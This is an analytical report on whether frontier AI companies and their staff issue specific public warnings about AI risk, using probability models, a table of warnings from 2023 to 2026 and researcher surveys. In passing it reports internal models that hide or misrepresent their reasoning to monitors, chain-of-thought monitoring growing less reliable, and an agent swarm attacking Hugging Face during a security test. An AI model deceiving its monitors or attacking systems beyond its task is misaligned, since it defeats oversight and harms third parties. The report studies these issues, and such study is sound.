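# Why the institutions best placed to warn about AI risk may be the least likely to do so

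## The claim, and the steps from a danger to a public warning

Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Their staff work with each new model before outsiders do, and they know things about its training, test results and failures that nobody else can look up. Many observers hold that these staff, who might be expected to warn first about a dangerous model, keep quiet or speak only in generalities, while the sharpest warnings come from academics, campaigners and people who have already resigned. Whether these observers are right affects how governments, investors and the public should interpret a company's silence, because these groups have few other ways to learn what an unreleased model can do.

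### Who is best placed

To give a useful warning, an institution needs access to the system, the expertise to interpret what it finds, and enough independence to speak. Frontier AI companies have far more access and expertise than anyone else. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of such companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their protective measures work, with only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. The signatories were campaigning for the right to speak, which might be a reason to discount their account, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits, describes the same gap. It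 reports that many developers invest substantially in safety, yet how they build, evaluate and safeguard their systems remains largely opaque to users, insurers, investors and policymakers.

Universities have expertise and more freedom, but little access to the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research on the obstacles: developers decide who can examine their models and what kind of access they get, and many rigorous audits require more than sending a model questions from outside. Researchers who probe a model also risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Academics are therefore less independent than they appear, because their next study may depend on the goodwill of a company that their last study embarrassed.

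Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, have a public mandate and no model to sell. But like other outside evaluators, they need the developers' cooperation to see inside an unreleased system. Outside evaluators typically get limited model access, technical information and time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can do rigorous outside evaluation. One proposed remedy is to place evaluators inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends giving them the same access as staff who do comparable risk work, and letting them publish at least quarterly with editorial control over what they write.

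### Where the claim comes from

The claim was originally about an academic discipline, AI research. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell recalls that by 2010 many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might not be a good thing, but that they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's best-selling textbook, was himself an insider. The Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) gives a similar order of events, with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coming first and Silicon Valley taking an interest later. In 2009 the field's scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel's conclusion, quoted in Yampolskiy's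 *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), expressed overall scepticism about a large-scale loss of control.

Even this early record is mixed, because some of the field's most central figures did raise concerns. Russell's magazine article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, adapted from his book, lists Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky among those who did.

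The argument closest to this report's claim is about money. Baum (2018), in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, examined how doubt about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, might serve political ends. His model was the tobacco industry, which promoted doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to hold off regulation. Baum argued that AI could be a harder case because the experts who assessed tobacco's harm were mostly outside the industry, whereas much of the expertise on superintelligence belongs to the people who would build it, and they have a direct incentive to avoid restrictions. He compared this to leaving the study of tobacco and cancer to the agronomists who grow the crop.

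Baum offered this as a forecast. He found hints of politicised doubt in 2018, but no campaign on the scale of the tobacco industry's. He cited a survey of 45 projects to build general AI, and only two of those projects dismissed concerns about its risks. He also foresaw the opposite strategy, in which companies profess concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluting firms advertise themselves as green.

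Russell suspected a different cause. He wrote that researchers had put a great deal of effort into "various forms of denial", and he singled out a report by the AI100 organisation that called superhuman robots probably not even possible. He found no argument behind the statement and attributed it mainly to tribalism, an instinct to close ranks against perceived attacks on the field. A researcher can have that instinct without owning shares in an AI company. However, Russell's evidence was remarks he had read or heard at conferences, and his account of the motive was a guess.

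Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, drew on both explanations. He argued that people whose salary, stock options and reputation depend on unobstructed AI development will struggle to accept that their product may be unsafe. He also reported that after a paper described how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted its authors to express concern about the effect on AI funding. This is direct evidence of pressure, but he did not name the researchers or say what they wanted done. More seriously, he assumed in his survey that the danger is real and looked for what causes people to doubt it, so his method cannot identify a sceptic who is right. He noted that thousands of leading practitioners had signed open letters on AI risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the profession is silent.

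In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky gave a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and he criticized the field of AI safety because nobody else had written one in the twenty-one years since he took up the problem. He allowed that others might have had the knowledge without the ability to write it up clearly, though he doubted it. He thought the field had come to consist of people who choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, a complaint that has little to do with money. If he is right, abolishing every confidentiality agreement in the industry would produce few new warnings of the kind he wanted, because few people had seen what he thought they should see. On Baum and Yampolskiy's account, by contrast, the knowledge exists or is within reach, and interests stand in its way.

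By 2024, former staff of the AI companies were also making the claim. Saunders (2024), a signatory of the open letter, told the US Senate that he resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith that AI companies would make responsible decisions by themselves.

### General and specific warnings

The simple claim that insiders do not warn is hard to sustain in late 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their most powerful internal models. Anthropic itself also listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its share offering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*.

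The prospectus entry is a *general warning*, meaning a statement that advanced AI as a whole could cause grave harm, without naming a particular system or decision. A *specific warning* is a checkable statement that a named system, practice or decision is unsafe. A general warning commits nobody to anything, whereas a regulator can act on a specific one within days.

Much of what insiders told Mills falls between a general warning and a specific one. Her sources described advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or write misleading accounts of it for the humans who monitor them. The fault is specific, but her report identifies no model or test, so outsiders cannot check it. The share of staff that "many employees" represents is also unknown. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may slow down even when doing so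 hurts it, and cited delays in training a recent model. A narrower version of the claim still stands: frontier companies and their staff issue general warnings freely but seldom issue specific ones in proportion to what they know.

*Voice* means telling someone with power to act about a problem, inside or outside the organisation. An engineer who takes a bad test result to her manager has used voice, even if the public never hears of it. Such pressure can work by itself. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that efforts to hold the companies to account, including objections by staff, have achieved a remarkable amount for little effort, partly because companies fear that disillusioned employees will leave. He is urging people to do more of this, and his claim is a judgement that doesn't rest on a count of cases. *Uptake* is how the audience responds to a warning,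 whether by believing it, answering it, acting on it or ignoring it.

### Five steps

Between a real danger and a public warning from the company lie at least five steps. Someone has to look, by running the test or study that could reveal the danger. Someone has to recognise the result as dangerous, and then voice it. Managers have to pass the message up to those who decide, and the institution has to release it. Let D stand for a real danger and L, R, V, M and I for the five steps in order. The chance of a public warning, given the danger, is then

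$$P(\text{warning} \mid D) = P(L \mid D)\, P(R \mid L, D)\, P(V \mid R, L, D)\, P(M \mid V, R, L, D)\, P(I \mid M, V, R, L, D)$$

Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds once all the earlier ones have. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Step | Chance, given the steps before | Running product | Where the evidence comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone looks | 0.8 | 0.8 | What companies study, publish and disclose |
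| Someone recognises the danger | 0.7 | 0.56 | What insiders believe about the risk; Who joins, who stays and who leaves |
| Someone voices it | 0.5 | 0.28 | What speaking out costs an employee; Why colleagues stay silent together |
| Managers pass it on | 0.6 | 0.168 | How organisations lose warnings raised inside them |
| The institution releases it | 0.5 | 0.084 | What companies study, publish and disclose |

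Every step in the table succeeds at least half the time, yet only about one real danger in twelve (8.4%) leads to a public warning. Nobody in the example has to lie or suppress anything on a large scale for this to happen. A single reform would not achieve much either. If every employee who recognised a danger reported it, the share would rise to 16.8%, and about five dangers in six would still pass without a public warning.

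This kind of arithmetic deserves suspicion. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, who objects that AI doomsday scenarios depend on a long sequence of if-then contingencies, any of which may fail. The same objection applies here, since anyone can make a probability small by splitting a process into enough steps and giving each a modest number. For the product to be meaningful, each step's probability must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. If a danger is plain enough for staff to recognise at once, they are also more likely to report it and managers will find it harder to keep quiet about, so the later probabilities may be higher than they seem when guessed separately.

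The figure for voice is the chance that at least one person speaks, not the chance that any given person does. If ten engineers recognised the danger and each had an independent 50% chance of reporting it, at least one would do so 99.9% of the time. For the figure to be as low as 0.5, either very few people must know of the danger, or those who know must hold back for shared reasons, such as the same contract, the same manager, or a belief that nobody else is worried. Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms is about that belief. Diane Vaughan's work on organisations is about the fourth step, and surveys of researchers cover the second.

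The chain also leaves out staff who bypass it by leaking, or by resigning and testifying as Saunders did. Suppose this happens in a tenth of the cases where someone has recognised the danger and the company has released nothing. That adds 0.1 × (0.56 − 0.084), or about 4.8 percentage points, and raises the chance that the public hears anything to roughly 13%.

Whether companies are the "least likely" to warn depends on whether one counts all dangers or only those an institution has already recognised. Suppose an outside evaluator has only a 0.2 chance of looking in the right place, the same 0.7 chance as the company of recognising the danger, and a 0.9 chance at each later step. Its overall chance of warning is about 0.10, hardly better than the company's 0.084. Once the danger has been recognised, though, the evaluator warns 73% of the time and the company 15%. The claim is most plausible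 when it is limited to recognised dangers. With the company's access, the evaluator's overall chance would rise to 41%, which is the reasoning behind proposals for embedded assessment.

### What silence proves

Suppose that an observer starts with a 20% belief that a new model is dangerous, and the company issues no warning. In the example above, silence follows a real danger 91.6% of the time. Assume for now that companies never warn without cause, so that silence always follows the absence of danger. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives

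$$P(D \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.916 \times 0.2}{0.916 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.186$$

The observer's belief that the model is dangerous falls from 20% to about 18.6%. Of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous, and the companies stay silent about 183 of those and all 800 harmless ones, so 183 of the 983 silent cases are dangerous. Silence is therefore only weak evidence of safety. If each of the five steps worked 95% of the time, the same silence would lower the belief to about 5%, and an outsider could reasonably take comfort from it.

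The assumption that companies never warn without cause is generous. Noema's essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that stories about superintelligence are deliberately used for political ends, and if warnings can serve those who issue them, some will come when there is no danger. If a company warns about 5% of its harmless models, its silence lowers the observer's belief that a model is dangerous only to 19.4%, and a warning raises it to about 30%. Under the earlier assumption, a warning would have been proof of danger. If the company warned about harmless models as often as dangerous ones, the observer would learn nothing from its warnings or its silence. A general warning is almost as uninformative about any one model, because a company can print it in a prospectus whatever its latest tests have found. A specific warning can be stronger evidence, because someone else can test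 whether it is true, provided that the company gives them access.

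## Who has warned, about what, and whether it served them

Frontier companies and their staff have warned the public about AI many times since 2023, especially in 2026. Few of these warnings are specific. Critics also suspect that the companies benefit from them, because talk of danger can advertise a product, encourage rules that hurt smaller rivals, or protect a company in court.

### The warnings since 2023

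The best-known warning is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the three leading AI companies signed it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Few executives of the larger technology firms signed, although Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, did. The statement was easy to sign for people who disagreed about nearly everything else, because it didn't name any model or propose any rule.

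Later warnings were longer but hardly easier to check. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* previewed a 38-page essay in which Amodei warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely. The following month, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* collected several statements by staff at AI companies, including a post by Hieu Pham of OpenAI that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing". It also reported that most people at these companies still expected to steer the technology without serious damage to society.

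On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and 1,324 by early August, when the programmer Simon Willison described it on his blog. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also lists Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left.

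The letter starts from the companies' own belief that they may be close to automating AI research (text reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). It adds that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, summarised the purpose as slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories left open when that would be. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, had gone much further with a letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories, but that letter was open to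 the general public.

Signing *Pacing the Frontier* was fairly safe at at least two of the companies, because employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their employers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within about a day, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is good evidence that more than a thousand people in the industry share the general worry, but it doesn't show whether they would contradict an employer about a particular model.

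*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay that OpenAI published on 6 September, came closer to a specific warning. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards. He also expected progress to continue into *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. He based this expectation on internal results that he did not describe.

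Pachocki's most checkable passage is about monitoring. A reasoning model writes out its thoughts, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. OpenAI trains its models on the results of this reasoning and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Staff can then read the reasoning for signs of trouble. He wrote that, according to OpenAI's own evaluations, the company can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

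Pachocki was writing about the Astra class of models, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. His warning about his employer's newest product was specific enough that a regulator could ask to see the evaluations. However, he gave no figures, and he added that Astra was significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may also have had little choice about raising the subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, reports that details of changes to the models' architecture had leaked and that Pachocki hurried to prevent misunderstandings about monitoring.

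Pachocki wanted governments to turn the companies' voluntary safety commitments into widely mandated "safety bars", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He said OpenAI was steering its research towards recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to remain at the frontier. On the day he called for a slowdown, OpenAI reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*).

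Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

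Amodei's plan had three steps: outside evaluators working within each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first, and he stressed that pacing would not mean halting training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation that included audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. The main example in his September essay was a competitor's failure, though he acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic. Pachocki used the Hugging Face attack to show where OpenAI's training had fallen short, and took his example of another fault from "a non-OpenAI model".

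Some staff were blunter. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, he accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. He put the risk that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks said that some developers feared extinction within "the next few years", according to The Daily Beast's *AI Insiders Issue Terrifying Warning to All Humanity*. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a genuine loss of control was entirely possible if nobody acted. He also told Axios that OpenAI had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, and that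 it was not the only company without one. Outsiders can check whether a company has such a policy, and legislators could require one.

Later in September, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies whether people can control the most capable AI models, published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on frominside.ai. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda, who still works at Google DeepMind, put it at 10% or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. These numbers are guesses about a future technology, and nobody can test them against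 an existing model.

Palisade Research concedes that its sample is unrepresentative. It approached people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams are overrepresented. It filmed 22 interviews and had released 12 when Smartmania wrote about the series. The only person from Anthropic in the series is Jeffrey Ladish, a former employee who is now Palisade's executive director.

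### What the list shows

The table below sorts these warnings by who made them and how specific they are. It also includes the caution about existential risk in Anthropic's share prospectus and the 2024 Right to Warn letter. The Hill reported that six of the letter's 13 signatories withheld their names.

| Source | Current or former insider | General or specific | Known cost to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
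| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Current, with many outsiders | General | None |
| Right to Warn letter, June 2024 | Current and former | Specific about confidentiality agreements | Six hid their names, presumably because they feared one |
| Amodei's essay, January 2026 | Current | General | None |
| Pham (OpenAI), February 2026 | Current | General | None |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Mostly current | General | None; OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
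| Pachocki (OpenAI), September 2026 | Current | General, and specific about monitoring the Astra models | None |
| Coxon (Anthropic), September 2026 | Former, from that day | General, with an accusation against two companies | His job |
| Hubinger (Anthropic), September 2026 | Current | General, and specific about the lack of an alignment plan | None |
| Marks (Anthropic), September 2026 | Current | General | None |
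| Ball (OpenAI), September 2026 | Current | General, and specific about the lack of an incident policy | None |
| Amodei (Anthropic), September 2026 | Current | General, citing incidents already public | None to him; Anthropic has to admit evaluators |
| frominside.ai, September 2026 | Current and former | General | None for those still employed |
| Anthropic's prospectus, 2026 | The company itself | General | Might deter investors |

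Current insiders appear in eleven of the thirteen rows, so the claim that insiders do not warn is false. The table better supports the narrower claim that they rarely say anything checkable about their own companies. Only four rows contain such a statement, and only one of those, Pachocki's, concerns a particular family of models.

Leaving a company seems to change what people demand more than how much detail they give. Coxon had already resigned when he posted, and he was no more specific than Hubinger, who had a job to lose. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, said in the frominside.ai interviews that superintelligence must not happen, while Pachocki and Amodei want to slow down on the way to it. This is only an impression from a few cases, and people who wanted a halt may have been the most likely to leave.

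The counts are weak evidence for several reasons. The list consists of warnings that drew press attention, and journalists prefer talk of extinction to a complaint about a test procedure. The rows are also hard to compare, since one covers 1,324 people and another covers a single post. Classifying warnings as general or specific takes judgement, and a stricter reader might not count Hubinger's remark about the missing plan as specific, because only someone inside Anthropic can confirm it. "None" in the last column means that nobody has reported harm to the person who gave the warning, so it would miss a researcher whose manager quietly passed her over for promotion.

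The table also leaves out the safety reports that companies publish with their models. These contain specific findings, so the table probably makes the companies look vaguer than they are. It also cannot show how many dangers staff recognised but never mentioned in public, so we can't tell whether the four specific warnings are a large or small share of what insiders knew.

### Danger as advertisement

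In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's inflated claims and recasts them as dangers. Critics who do this tell the public, just as the industry's salesmen do, that the product is immensely powerful. Vinsel was mainly complaining about academics and journalists, but the idea applies more strongly when the critic is the manufacturer, because a company that calls its next model a threat to civilisation is also telling investors that the model will be extraordinary.

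In 2023, the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues made a related argument against an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They objected that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what the systems can do and draws attention away from harms companies already cause, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. If they are right, a warning about extinction helps a company even when it brings in no sales, because it displaces complaints that a court or a labour inspector could act on.

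This argument's claim that the danger is imaginary has weakened since 2023, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls such events "legitimately scary", though it dismisses any percentage given for the chance of human extinction as guesswork.

The timing of warnings has also raised suspicion about motives. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to US securities regulators by the time Amodei published his September essay. Quartz had already read his January essay as partly a positioning statement. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the readings of the September essay, though he takes Amodei's worries at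 face value. But a company that is nearly always raising money will publish nearly everything close to a fundraising round, so timing is real evidence of motive only if warnings become more frequent when more money is at stake.

Amodei provides better evidence that caution can benefit a company. In the November essay, he writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes respond in the same way. He describes this as a way to spread good behaviour, and it may well be, but it also means that a reputation for taking danger seriously has commercial value for Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and Google for the same researchers.

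Big Technology, however, argues that the warnings are terrible marketing. They encourage politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies must grow quickly to justify their valuations, and they could hurt the planned share sales of OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' September *Behind the Curtain* column described the companies as "in full panic" about public hostility to AI and data centres. It also noted that they work with models weeks before anyone else sees them. An accurate warning about an unreleased model would therefore sound like hype to people who know only the products on sale.

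The advertising theory is also poor at predicting who warns. If talk of extinction sold AI, the largest sellers should have warned the most, but in the years after ChatGPT appeared, the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia mostly played down the danger or avoided the subject. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company gained perhaps the most from the boom, was among the most dismissive. A defender of the theory can answer that established firms and start-ups have different needs. Microsoft sells to cautious corporate customers and has a large business to protect from regulators, whereas a young company raising billions for an unproven product may gain more if people are awed by it.

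The changes in Altman's public statements could be responses to the evidence or to his audience. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and about six months later said he did not think everyone was going to go extinct. An essay he published in September 2024 did not mention extinction. By July 2026 he was telling reporters that he and White House officials had discussed the need to slow down.

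### Rules that burden rivals

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, an outcome now called regulatory capture. The simplest way to do this is through fixed costs. Suppose a law made every AI developer spend $20 million a year on audits. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the law even though it would have to pay too.

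Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. A few months earlier, Altman had told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models, the kind of rule Ng had in mind. Ng has a financial interest too, since he founds and invests in AI start-ups.

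Some of what Anthropic asks for would hurt competitors directly. Amodei supports restricting the sale of advanced chips to China, as reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He has also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's, although Willison quotes him as saying that Anthropic has never advocated banning models that anyone can download. He may be right that these measures would make the world safer, but they would also leave Anthropic with fewer strong rivals.

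Even a slowdown that treated every company alike could favour the leader. If a company is six months ahead and everyone then works at half speed, its closest rival needs twelve months to reach the point where the leader was when the slowdown began. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which makes the plan easier for companies to accept but also for critics to distrust.

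The companies' opposition to binding rules, the usual evidence that they aren't warning in order to get such rules, proves less than it seems to. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers, and the governor vetoed it. A company that wanted rules only for its rivals would also have opposed the bill, because its main duties applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which would have burdened the large companies and spared most small ones.

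The lobbying counts against the idea that these companies want strict regulation in general. It also supports a complaint by Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, who wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying their lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios. In the same week, Pachocki called for mandatory safety bars and outside auditors.

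For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Issuing general warnings while resisting specific duties fits their worry better than Ng's, and it resembles the strategy of professed concern that Baum foresaw in 2018.

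### Cover in court and in argument

US securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the main risks to investors. If it omits a risk that later materialises, shareholders may sue, whereas listing a remote risk has little downside. Companies therefore have an incentive to list too much, so Anthropic's mention of existential risk is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks it is. Since no shareholders would survive extinction to sue, the disclosure makes more sense as legal cover for smaller disasters, or for the regulation and public hostility that fear of extinction could bring. It still has some value as evidence because Anthropic addressed it to people whose money it wanted and whom it would normally try to reassure.

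Warnings can also serve as excuses. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* acknowledged that no company can afford to step back alone, according to Axios. If that is true, it is up to governments to stop development, and each company can keep building while it waits for them. Irving rejects this argument. Smartmania reports that he told Reuters that the companies overestimate how much of the problem is coordination, and that they could stop on their own.

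### Telling sincere warnings from strategic ones

People who issue warnings usually insist that they are sincere. "This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon wrote in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind instead told viewers of her frominside.ai interview to distrust her because the lab pays her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. Her advice is sound, because a speaker with a hidden motive would make the same claims of sincerity.

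Coxon's more useful claim is that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express fear in private. A company that exaggerated danger for profit would sound calmer in private than in public, but he describes the reverse. So far this is one man's account of private conversations. He gave up his job to share it, though Big Technology notes that public criticism of AI companies can lead to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups.

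An observation helps to separate the two explanations only if one of them makes it more likely than the other does. Let S stand for the hypothesis that a company's warnings are sincere, T for the hypothesis that they are merely strategic, and E for the observation. Bayes' rule in its odds form is

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(T \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(T)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid T)}$$

Suppose an observer initially thinks S and T equally likely. A general warning on the eve of a share sale doesn't change that belief if both kinds of company would issue one. Now suppose, again with invented figures, that at each product launch a sincere company has a 20% chance of publishing a specific warning that hurts its own sales, and a strategic company has a 2% chance. One such warning raises the observer's belief in sincerity from 50% to 91%. One launch without a warning lowers it only from 50%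 to 45%, but ten in a row lower it to about 12%. That last figure assumes the launches are independent, which is not quite true, because a sincere company whose models are all harmless has nothing to warn about at any of them.

Pachocki's passage on monitoring is the closest thing in the table to a warning that goes against the interests of whoever gives it. Three days after OpenAI released a new model, he told customers and regulators that the company's main method of monitoring its models was becoming less reliable. The earlier leak makes the passage weaker evidence, since OpenAI may have expected the subject to come up anyway.

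Delays and lost sales can count in the same way when outsiders can verify them. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but adds that at other times it does not, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after the attack on Hugging Face, but the incident was already public, and a company that cared only about its reputation might have paused as well. A costly delay that a company announced before anyone outside knew of a problem would be much harder to explain as strategy.

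Internal emails and minutes that surface in lawsuits or official inquiries would be better still, because they could confirm or refute what Coxon says about private fear. Researchers could also compare what a company tells investors, customers and legislators in the same month, or check whether it issues more warnings in the weeks before a fundraising than in other weeks. None of this would settle the matter completely, because a warning can be both sincere and profitable. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers profited from them because the shops were shut. An AI company may likewise employ people who are sincerely afraid, and give the most publicity to those whose fears suit its plans.

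The companies' lobbying on legislation is a more immediate test of the strategic explanation. Pachocki wants auditors or public agencies to enforce safety bars, and Amodei's outline includes testing and audits. If their companies' lobbyists support bills that impose those duties on the companies' own next models, the strategic explanation becomes much less convincing. If the lobbyists try to weaken such bills, as Bores says OpenAI has done in Massachusetts, the two essays are evidence of what Pachocki and Amodei believe but little evidence of what their companies will accept.

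## What insiders believe about the risk

Most of the evidence on researchers' beliefs suggests that insiders don't warn less because they see less danger. AI researchers in industry put about the same odds on catastrophe as academics do, and staff at frontier companies seem to take the most extreme scenarios more seriously than academics do. The main weakness of this evidence is that the large surveys include few frontier-company staff and cover their views on AI in general, not on their own employer's next model. Specific warnings depend on beliefs about that model, and if the people who work with it every day know it is harmless, they could be honest and still give few warnings.

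### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the largest surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the one from October 2023, for which the group emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The invitations offered $50 and described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong views about danger would not be especially likely to answer.

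Respondents gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures. The median was the same for researchers in industry and in academia. On a separate question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, industry respondents were slightly more hopeful. Their median probability for an extremely good outcome was 12.75%, against 10% for academics, but the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both groups.

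This counts against the idea that a company salary makes researchers calm about AI. The comparison is crude, though, because "industry" covers far more than the handful of companies that train frontier models. Equal medians can also hide large differences. Five people who answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20% have the same median as five who answer 0, 1, 5, 50 and 90%, but the first group's mean is about 7% and the second's is about 29%. If a small number of frontier-company staff in the sample were extremely worried, or not worried at all, the industry median would hardly move.

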